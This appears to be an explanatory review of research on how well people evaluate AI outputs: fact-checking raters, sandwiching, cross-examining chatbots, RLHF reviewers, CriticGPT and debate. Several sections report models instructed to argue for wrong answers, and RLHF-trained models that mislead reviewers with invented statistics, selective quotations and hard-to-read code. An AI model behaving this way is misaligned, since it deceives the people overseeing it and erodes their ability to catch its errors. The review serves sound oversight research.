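| Help given to third-wave raters | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences after routing |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, plus confidence | 88.9% |

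Experienced raters with no help thus matched half of the two-point improvement that the 91.3% result had seemed to credit to evidence.

One plausible explanation is that people had learned to find good evidence for themselves. A study of image labelling, *Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023), found a similar pattern. In the first three rounds, AI proposals raised annotators' scores by 3.27 points on a 100-point measure of accuracy. By the last three rounds, annotators had improved both with and without proposals, and the benefit had shrunk to 0.41 points. The time saved by using proposals also fell, from 13.5 minutes to 4.6.

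A display that helps new evaluators may not help the same people a few months later, or may make their judgments worse. An organisation that buys or builds such tools would miss this if it tested them only once, on new recruits.

### Whether the raters learned

Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. But they compared one group of raters with a later group, which gives weaker evidence than following the same people over time. Several things other than practice could have raised the average.

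Average accuracy could rise between waves without anyone learning if the better raters were more likely to return. For example, if half of the first-wave raters were right 83% of the time and the other half 67%, and only the better half came back, the average would rise from 75% to 83%. Jain and colleagues describe the third-wave raters as higher-performing, which is consistent with both learning and selective return. In the forecasting tournament, however, untrained people who returned for another season were no better than newcomers, so returning isn't always a sign of skill.

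Differences between raters can be large enough to matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than any demographic factor, and sceptics caught more errors. A pool of raters that gradually lost the members who trusted AI most would become more accurate without any training.

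All three waves drew on the same 1,918 sentences, so some raters may have seen a sentence more than once. If sentences were assigned at random, someone who had already rated 50 would see a repeat about once in every 38 sentences. Repeats were more likely among the hard sentences, because the second wave used only the 611 on which the AI was least confident. Seeing a sentence again doesn't help much if nobody has told you the answer. The exception is a rater who saw the AI's evidence or verdict on a sentence in an assisted condition and later rated it alone. Repeats probably explain little of the rise on the full set, though they could explain more of it on the 280.

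Memory is harder to rule out in a series of experiments on COVID-19 claims. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), researchers repeated a fact-checking task several times with new and returning workers. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a later account of this work, reports that groups of only returning workers agreed with one another more, and treats this as improvement through experience. But each worker judged only eight statements, and the returning workers judged the same set again.

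The later raters may have done better because they tried harder. Jain and colleagues tested one version of this idea in the second wave by doubling the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted accuracy on the hard sentences rose from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance. On the sentences the AI got wrong, it rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was barely significant. The third-wave rise on the hard sentences was 6.8 points, about four times the overall effect of the bonus. Beck and colleagues also found that performance pay had no consistent effect. Paying people more doesn't seem to reproduce whatever changed, although people who keep coming back to a task may care about the work for other reasons.

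Raters completed about 25 ratings an hour in the first wave and about 13 in the third. In the image-labelling experiment in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), longer times were associated with higher accuracy. But Shi and colleagues found that large increases in time did not reliably bring gains.

The comparison of speeds is also weak. The third-wave figure averages one unassisted condition with three assisted ones, and every kind of help slowed people down. The first-wave figure is uncertain because the team recruited for 800 hours of rating and collected about 10,200 ratings, which would be only 13 an hour if raters filled all that time. Unassisted raters may therefore not have slowed down at all. If they did, some of the improvement came from extra care, which an employer could also get by asking for fewer ratings per hour.

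Raters could mark a sentence as not needing assessment or decline to judge it. The researchers counted both as errors because every sentence in the set contained a factual claim. A rater who learned to avoid those options would score higher without getting any better at checking facts, and what they learned wouldn't transfer to another task.

The majority votes suggest what kind of mistakes practice removed, but the paper reports the first-wave figure inconsistently. Jain and colleagues give it as 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in the appendix. The third-wave majority was 85.8%. If the appendix is right, individuals improved by 7.6 points while the majority improved by only 1.1. Practice would then have removed mostly scattered mistakes, which voting removes anyway, and left most of the shared ones. If the main text is right, the majority improved by 5.2 points, so raters must have overcome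 some shared mistakes too.

The waves also differed in the number of ratings per sentence, with about 5.3 in the first and 3.6 in the third. Larger panels tend to vote more accurately, so the comparison probably understates the improvement. Shi and colleagues had the same problem on one set of questions, where their unassisted panels had about seven voters and their assisted panels about three. Assistance looked harmful until they corrected the imbalance.

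At least some of the improvement probably came from learning, since repeats and bonuses seem too weak to explain all of it. The share due to learning is unclear because a change in who took part could also explain much of the improvement. Unassisted accuracy rose, but the raters were judging old sentences, and no group of newcomers rated those sentences at the same time for comparison. The study did not test whether the skill lasted or carried over to other material. A better experiment would follow the same raters for several months, give them new sentences each time, and have beginners rate those sentences in the same week.

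It is also unclear what the raters would have been learning from. They got immediate feedback on the opening quiz, but during the main task they were not told which of their ratings were wrong. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, that is a poor way to build expertise. Jain and colleagues propose something better, an AI assistant that "aims to teach human raters" and makes them more accurate over time. They did not test such an assistant, and their evidence display was not built for teaching.

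Even a large gain in people's accuracy does little for the final ratings if they judge only a small part of the material. Individual accuracy rose by 7.6 points between the first and third waves, but overall accuracy after routing rose by only one point, from 89.3% to 90.3%, because people decided just 280 of the 1,918 sentences. If the AI could rate more sentences with high confidence and get them right, people's share would shrink further, and the benefit of training would have to come from the few hardest cases.

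### Professional annotators

People who label data for a living often get detailed guidelines, regular tests and corrections from a supervisor, which the Prolific raters lacked. This should make it easier for them to learn, but there is little controlled evidence on whether it does.

Practice alone had modest effects in *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), in which people labelled attempts at social influence in texts and then repeated part of the work. Their average time per text fell from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes. Agreement among experts rose from 0.383 to 0.405, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among non-experts barely changed, going from 0.290 to 0.286.

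Feedback may help more. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups who wrote and corrected chatbot test conversations for IBM over about a year. One group worked inside the company and heard directly from the researchers. The other worked for an outside firm and heard from them only through an intermediary. The inside group produced better conversations, though fewer and less varied ones. But IBM paid the inside group by the hour, while the outside group was paid per task, so feedback wasn't the only difference. Creating a good test conversation is also a different skill from judging one.

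The most relevant evidence comes from Meta. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe how the company checks AI agents that talk to customers on behalf of businesses. Human reviewers and an AI judge decide whether the agent did what the customer wanted. If it failed, they also decide whether the agent was at fault or the business had never supplied the necessary information. Auditors then check both sets of labels. The main measure is the net detection rate:

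**Net detection rate = share of real failures flagged − share of successes wrongly flagged**

The net detection rate is 1 for a perfect reviewer and 0 for one who flags everything or nothing. Unlike plain accuracy, it doesn't rise just because the AI makes fewer mistakes. The imaginary evaluator from the first section caught 60% of an AI's errors alone and wrongly rejected 40% of its right answers. With AI help, they caught 20% and wrongly rejected 5%. Their accuracy rose from 60% to 87.5%, but their net detection rate fell from 0.20 to 0.15.

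Over four and a half months, the human reviewers' net detection rates rose by between 0.11 and 0.16, depending on what they were judging. The AI judge's rates rose by between 0.17 and 0.55. Its largest gain was in spotting failures that were the agent's own fault, which it had at first done no better than chance. These figures cover one agent in one region.

Raters received training during this period, but the guidelines, the AI judge and the audit sample also changed, so Luo and Gao can't say how much the training contributed. Selection also contributed. Every two weeks the company tested reviewers on conversations with known answers, and the results led to more than 70 reassignments. When performance dropped on one product, an investigation raised the share of failed conversations that reviewers caught from 58% to 80%. This was a recovery from the drop, so it doesn't show that reviewers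 rose above their usual level.

The company's process protects people's own judgment by having the first reviewer label a conversation without seeing the AI judge's answer. If the two disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. For one agent, this combined process correctly judged task completion 82.1% of the time, compared with 75.6% for the AI judge and 67.9% for human reviewers alone. Some of that advantage must come from the stronger reviewers who handle disputed cases, and Luo and Gao give no margin of error for the differences.

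After these gains, the reviewers' scores barely moved for ten weeks. Then their labels began to match the auditors' completely. Luo and Gao treat this as a measurement failure rather than perfect accuracy, so it's impossible to tell from their data whether the reviewers kept their new skill after that point.

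## Laypeople questioning a chatbot about exam answers

The fact-checkers who rated Gemini's sentences could search the web, and an ordinary person could check most of the claims. People who supervise stronger AI may have to judge answers in fields they have never studied, with the AI as their main source of information. Researchers have put laypeople in this position, and one team taught them to question a model in ways meant to expose its mistakes.

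### Sandwiching

These experiments build on a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The model is more capable at some task than one group of people and less capable than another group, the experts. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end.

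Cotra's example was medical advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had absorbed far more about illness than most laypeople know, but by default it imitated a random internet user. If people with no medical training could reliably get good advice from it, their method might also work where no expert exists to check the answer. One reader of the post replied that this is an old problem without a good solution. A business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract is in the same position, and an owner who also knows the law would usually get a better contract.

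Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts guide a model in specifying software, and experts judge how closely the result matches what the user wanted. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

### The first experiment

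*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the first test of sandwiching at Anthropic. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, and others from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories of about 5,000 words. For QuALITY, participants had five minutes to answer, which was too little time to read the story. They could ask an Anthropic chatbot anything and reset the conversation to clear its memory.

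| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

People using the model clearly did better than either the model or people alone. But each task had only five participants, and the researchers left out the best one from each. Those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, better than the model, and the experiment needed people who did worse than the model on their own. The results therefore describe eight people, chosen partly because they had room to benefit.

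The participants' notes describe techniques that a course in questioning AI could teach. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked for definitions and background before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the chat between questions, and looked for inconsistencies. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and checked that it was in the text.

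The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which is the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein recommend. Accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the 100 assisted questions, and three of the eight participants did not improve. Eight people are too few to rule out a modest gain, and the questions covered so many subjects that seeing one answer was little help with the next. Participants also remained overconfident, though they could have learned when to doubt the model even across different subjects. When the group's combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

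### Answering when you know and deferring when you don't

The participants credited their questioning, but there is a simpler explanation. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and suggested that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. This requires no skill at detecting the model's errors. It works because the person and the model know different things:

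**Gain over the model alone = share of questions the person knows × the model's error rate on those questions**

A rough calculation suggests that people could get close to the actual score of 75.4% by deferring to the model whenever they don't know the answer. If they guess among four options whenever they don't know, a score of 57.2% on the exam questions means they know about 43% of the answers. If they instead defer on the other 57% to a model that is right 57.2% of the time, they would score 43% + 57% × 57.2%, or about 75.6%.

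The close match is partly luck, because people aren't perfectly aware of what they know, and the questions that stump them are probably harder than average for the model too. But it shows that people could have reached the exam result without any successful cross-examination. The same calculation for the story questions gives 72%, about five points below the actual 76.8%, so checking quotations against the text is more likely to have helped there.

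Recchia and colleagues compared the length of conversations with participants' accuracy. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who sent more than one message were less likely to be right, as were people who reset the conversation to cross-examine the model. On the story questions, length made no detectable difference.

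One would expect this pattern if people mostly succeeded by knowing the answer or by taking the model's first reply. It doesn't show that longer questioning did any harm. People presumably ask more about harder questions, so difficulty could explain both the long conversations and the errors.

If the simpler explanation is right, the benefit disappears as models improve. The strategy gains about 18 points over the model alone when the model is wrong on 43% of the questions a person knows, but only about two points when it is wrong on 5% of them. Once the model correctly answers every question the person knows, the strategy gains nothing, and the person has no way to catch the remaining errors.

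### Teaching people to cross-examine

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 was right on three of each person's four questions. Participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

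An 18-minute tutorial covered the strategies that Bowman's participants had recommended. It told people to ask about specific facts, to get the model to explain its answer and then quiz it on parts of the explanation, and to ask about each option separately. It also told them to reset the conversation often, because the model tended to stay consistent with its mistakes. Participants first answered alone, then questioned the model and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question.

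Laypeople's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Always accepting the model's direct answer would have given them 75%, and the difference was statistically significant.

The model's direct answer was wrong in 192 of the 768 cases. After questioning the model, people got 72 of these right, an error-catching rate of 37.5%. Flipping a coin would have caught half. By the first section's formula, to reach 71% accuracy overall, they must also have rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers, which is more than the number of wrong answers they caught.

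Everyone took the tutorial, so the experiment didn't cleanly test whether the teaching helped. Untutored people might have done worse. The experiment shows only that people who had been taught the strategies still did worse than they would have by deferring.

The researchers did vary one kind of help. Before the conversation, half the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This group scored 73% and the other group 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the arguments improved accuracy where the model's own answer was wrong, and did not detectably reduce it where the model was right. People who had read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, which probably explains the improvement. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

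Participants who saw both arguments had worse Brier scores than those who didn't, 0.376 against 0.329. The others deferred to the model more confidently, which improves the score when the model is right three-quarters of the time. Brier scores alone would therefore favor the group that caught fewer errors.

Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's direct answer was wrong:

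| What happened | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The participant drew out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both | 40 |
| The model supported the right answer this time | 20 |
| The participant got no useful information | 6 |
| The participant apparently chose the opposite of what they intended | 4 |
| The participant consulted an outside source | 1 |
| The participant already knew the answer | 1 |

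Skilful questioning produced a right answer in 40 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, or about one in five.

### Checking answers online

People can verify very little in seven minutes with only a chatbot. For a second study, the researchers hired 106 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, choosing people who had done well on a trial version. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, in much the same fields as before. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They gave their probabilities before seeing the answer, after reading it, and after the research.

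Half of them also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. For an exam question that asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry," the list suggested looking up the two candidate words for crying. The lists didn't help, as people who received them scored 73% and the others 74%. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help a non-expert.

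Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in the second wave, where they earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. A wrong legal argument can contain a dozen true statements, so someone who checks them one at a time will mostly find confirmation.

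The researchers had ten other people answer the questions using only web searches, without the AI's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who saw the AI's answers, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the AI's answers seem to have pulled everyone's scores towards the AI's own accuracy, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. An organisation looking for good evaluators would do better to test them before they see any AI answers.

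### Learning how far to trust an AI

Someone who can't judge an answer might still learn how much to trust its source. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of these questions with an AI, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was correct.

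For some participants the AI was right in all of the first four conversations, and for others it was wrong in all four. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's side in that last conversation:

| | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
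| Experiment 2, without feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Experiment 3, without feedback | 38% | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the last question was one the participant had been unsure about. In the third, it was one they had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so everyone who switched gave up a correct answer. The third experiment is also the best test of feedback, because the researchers randomly assigned who received it.

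People who received feedback relied much less on an AI that had been wrong, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably change how much people relied on it. In the second experiment, people rated the consistently wrong AI as making more errors than the consistently right one, but they followed its advice just as often.

People also started out trusting the AI and lost trust only when they saw it fail. In a fourth experiment, everyone received feedback. People who disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation ended up agreeing 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 50% of the time when it was another person. After four conversations in which GPT-5 was right only half the time, people who disagreed with it ended up agreeing 55% of the time.

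Feedback can also make people easier to mislead. In the third experiment, 67% of those who had learned from feedback that the AI was reliable let it talk them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had seen an equally good AI but received no feedback. They were right that the AI was generally reliable, but knowing this didn't help them notice that this particular answer was wrong. With an AI that is right 98% of the time, about nine people in ten would see no errors in five conversations, so they would learn from the feedback to defer to the AI.

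The conversations were short, averaging little more than a minute in the first experiment, and the AI was instructed to persuade. Ordinary chatbots don't usually try to defend false answers, though training on human approval may produce similar behavior. Participants were also bad at telling error from deception, which an evaluator looking for a deceptive model would need to do. In the first experiment, those who talked to the consistently wrong AI thought it was about as likely to be making mistakes as to have been instructed to mislead them.

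### Losing the option of "I don't know"

To answer when you know and defer when you don't, you have to be able to tell whether you know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that AI advice can disrupt that judgment. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose a model that was almost always wrong on these questions, so accepting its advice would rarely improve a score.

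In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the AI. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments without rewards for accuracy, people without AI answered 27.5% of questions correctly and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. So the AI's advice filled gaps in people's knowledge but also replaced right answers they would have given themselves. Average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with AI in the one experiment that measured it.

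Paying for accuracy helped a little. In the fourth experiment, some people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. Among those with AI access, the payments raised the share of questions declined from 2% to 8% and the share answered correctly from 11% to 16%. With the same payments, people without AI declined 41% of questions. Showing the AI's answer automatically had much the same effect as letting people request it.

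The setting was extreme, and participants had no way of knowing that the AI was so poor. Most people's experience of chatbots gives them reason to expect a useful answer. With a reliable model, fewer refusals could be good, but nobody has yet tested whether refusals fall as sharply when the advice is usually right. For oversight, though, refusals are valuable because they show which items an organisation should send to someone better qualified.

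### What questioning can do without knowledge

Cross-examination mainly detects inconsistency. It worked on GPT-3.5 because that model often contradicted itself when it was wrong. A questioner would find far fewer contradictions in a model that held a false belief consistently or deceived competently.

Recchia and colleagues also tested whether an AI could imitate good questioning. They showed GPT-3.5 each participant's conversation and told it to use the same strategy on 72 new questions, where its usual accuracy was 75%. Only one participant's strategy raised accuracy by nearly ten points, to 84.9%. That participant had held unusually long conversations, which seem to have helped mainly by giving the model more steps in which to reconsider its answer. A model that already reasons at length before answering would gain less from this.

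Two-option questions also make the method look more useful than it would be in practice, because someone who stops believing answer A can choose B and be right. An evaluator who finds a contradiction in a 40-page legal analysis knows only that something is wrong with it. That helps if they can pass the document to a lawyer, but it doesn't tell them which conclusion to accept.

Talking to the AI gave the truth little advantage unless the person already knew something about the subject. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations from their four experiments in which the AI's past record couldn't have affected whether it was arguing for the truth. Among people who had been 50% confident in their original answer, the AI was about equally persuasive whether it argued for a true answer or a false one. Among people who had been 90% confident, true answers had an advantage of about 17 points, almost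 entirely because people who were confident and correct resisted false arguments.

Strategy advice alone is therefore best suited to helping people decide which answers to check again. It is not yet known whether practice could make them better at this. Bowman and colleagues suggested letting participants practise one task with feedback, then testing them on another without it. This experiment could show whether people learn to question an AI or only how much to trust it, if it included an untrained comparison group and scored participants separately on the model's right and wrong answers.

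## Reviewers of models trained to win approval

The laypeople who questioned GPT-3.5 could sometimes tell it was wrong because it contradicted itself. Training a model on human approval tends to remove mistakes like that, because people notice them and mark the answer down, but it doesn't penalize mistakes that people overlook. After such training, a model may make fewer errors while its evaluators catch a smaller share of them.

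### How approval training selects errors

Suppose reviewers catch 80% of a model's obvious errors and 20% of its subtle ones, and 70% of its errors are obvious. They catch 62% of all its errors (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Developers then train the model on the reviewers' approval, and errors of each kind survive in proportion to how often reviewers miss them. Of every 100 original errors, 14 obvious ones (70 × 0.2) and 24 subtle ones (30 × 0.8) remain. Reviewers catch 42% of the remaining errors. After a second round of training, they catch 28% of those still left.

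The reviewers in this example are as skilled as they were at the start. If the model replaced the 62 lost errors with right answers, it has also improved. But a model that can't find the right answer can still win approval by replacing an obvious error with a subtle one.

The example also shows that a course for reviewers would have to teach them to catch subtle errors. After the first round, learning to catch every obvious error would raise the share of errors they catch only from 42% to 49%. To get back to 62%, they would have to catch about half of the subtle errors instead of a fifth.

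### An experiment with readers and programmers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. In one task, a model answered a two-option question about a long passage from QuALITY and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

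The researchers did not use the reviewers' own verdicts to train the models. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments in an earlier study and the other on comparisons of chatbots' answers by users of the website Chatbot Arena. For programming they had too little human data, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of each problem's official tests. They chose this rule after a pilot in which reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different reviewers' verdicts.

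The 35 readers were native English speakers hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to check each answer against the passage. The ten programmers were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers had started with 45 readers and 20 programmers, but dismissed ten from each group for poor work or cheating after everyone had judged ten practice items. They paid participants more for correct verdicts.

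| | Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model based on earlier judges | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model based on Chatbot Arena | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it raised reviewers' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points. In the first reading condition, reviewers were wrong more often than right on a two-way choice after RLHF. The researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection, so the incorrect outputs that reviewers still rejected include some in which they had not identified an error.

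Reviewers' comments describe how RLHF changed the models' outputs. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, it stuck to its answer and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotations. The programming model's output also changed after RLHF. It wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which reviewers found hard to follow, and made fewer of the common mistakes they checked for first.

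### Harder outputs or weaker reviewers

The same people judged outputs from before and after RLHF, so strictly speaking their ability to evaluate didn't change, though Wen and colleagues describe RLHF as weakening it. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the condition, made more errors on the outputs from after RLHF. They put no less effort into those outputs. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

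These reviewers needed a skill they may never have had, whereas deskilling is the loss of a skill. At least in programming, the skill they needed looks teachable. One faulty program passed all four of a reviewer's tests, which convinced the reviewer that it was certainly correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests. It would have had less than a 1% chance of passing four official tests picked at random. The reviewer apparently needed better tests more than extra time or a deeper understanding of the code. This is one example that the researchers chose, but it fits the pilot, where reviewers avoided complex inputs such as very large numbers.

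### A dispute about the training

It is less certain whether ordinary RLHF has such a large effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reading model was given only the first few hundred words of each story during training. They estimated that 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. When they reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

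They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, gave it the full stories and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy was near chance, though it no longer fell as reward rose.

Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argued that shortened inputs are common outside the richest companies, and that they had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended.

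Chandna and colleagues have the better case on the reading task. A model that can't see the evidence has little to gain from honesty, so approval training should do the most harm there. But they didn't repeat the human study, and their findings don't change its result that people missed more errors in the later outputs. The programming result is more reliable. They found that about 30% of problem descriptions had been cut off, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The main weakness of the programming result is that it comes from ten reviewers, and the rise in their average error rate was only just statistically significant.

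### How much training would offset the rise

A course would have to remove about 32% of programmers' mistakes to bring their error rate back down from 45.7% to 31.3%. It would have to remove 27% of the readers' mistakes in one condition and 15% in the other.

The Google DeepMind fact-checkers made about 31% fewer errors in the third wave than in the first, though changes in who took part may explain much of that. The Good Judgment Project's course improved forecasting scores by about 10%. Offsetting the rise would therefore take an improvement at the upper end of what earlier studies have found, and those studies didn't use material from models trained to win the judges' approval. Wen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't compare reviewers of different ability, so their data can't show how much skill would have helped.

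The programmers' error-catching rate also fell, from 70.4% to 52.1%, on the pairs in which both programs were wrong. They could restore it without any new skill by rejecting more programs, including ones that work.

Even a real gain might be temporary, because if developers used the better reviewers' verdicts to train the next model, its remaining errors would be the ones those reviewers miss. But better reviewers would miss fewer errors, which would leave the model less to exploit. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for being correct, as perfect reviewers would, reviewers' approval of wrong outputs rose far less than under the ordinary rewards, and the programmers' confidence became a better guide to whether outputs were correct. Skilled evaluators may thus do more good by supplying the ratings that train a model than by inspecting it afterwards. No one has tested this with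 evaluators who are better than average but far from perfect.

### Letting AI point out the flaws

The usual reply to this problem is to give reviewers an AI critic. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built one at OpenAI called CriticGPT. They made it as follows:

1. Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug.
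2. The contractors compared several AI-written critiques of the code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train a version of GPT-4 to write critiques.

For comparison, contractors from the same pool reviewed code themselves. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with naturally occurring errors, other contractors preferred its critique to the human one 63% of the time.

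Some contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and edited it. Raters preferred these joint reviews to unaided human ones 60% of the time, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's own reviews. The joint reviews were about as thorough in finding bugs as CriticGPT's and had fewer trivial complaints and imaginary bugs, though unaided human reviews had the fewest. Contractors often deleted a suggested comment but seldom wrote a new one.

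In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person read the critique and judged the problem serious in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated a supposedly flawless answer as seriously flawed only 6% of the time. These numbers aren't fully comparable, because the first comes only from answers that CriticGPT had already flagged. There was also no answer key, so some reviewers may have accepted a complaint that was wrong.

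In a smaller experiment, McAleese and colleagues knew which solutions were correct. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem worked, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic didn't significantly improve their choices. The critic itself had usually missed the bugs, which were so hard to see that the researchers had needed many attempts to get solutions containing them.

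None of this shows whether people became better reviewers. The researchers didn't test contractors without the critic after they had used it, and they note that few studies follow contractors over the long term. They predict in their conclusion that AI critics will keep improving and add, "Human intelligence will not." But their explanation for the contractors' poor results leaves open the possibility that training could help. They think people working alone did poorly mainly because they made fewer comments, and less because they didn't know particular code libraries or because the bugs were difficult. Asking people for longer reviews would be easy to try, although more comments would probably also mean more false alarms.

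### People as judges of debates

A reviewer may not be able to tell when a critic is wrong. Debate adds an opponent who can rebut the critic. Irving and Askell guessed that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability, but later experiments have mostly measured average judges.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people judge answers to questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Two debaters who had read the story each defended a different answer, and could show the judge short quotations that software had checked against the text. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the judge questioned a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is meant to imitate the worst case of RLHF, a persuasive model with no one to contradict it. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's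 debate team, took turns as debaters and judges.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions with AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and the system kept the one that another copy of the model rated most persuasive. The team recruited 30 human judges and kept 21 after a trial, based on their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. The team also ran the experiment with AI models as judges.

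| Judges and experts | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human judges, human experts | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| Michael and colleagues: human judges, GPT-4 as expert | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| Khan and colleagues: human judges, GPT-4-Turbo as expert | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues: AI judges, GPT-4-Turbo as expert | 76% | 54% | 48% |

People who can read the whole story get about 90% of such questions right, and human judges of good debates came close to that. The poor result with GPT-4 debaters in the earlier study was probably due to weak debating. GPT-4 quoted much less of the story than human debaters did, and over a third of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer than when it defended the right one.

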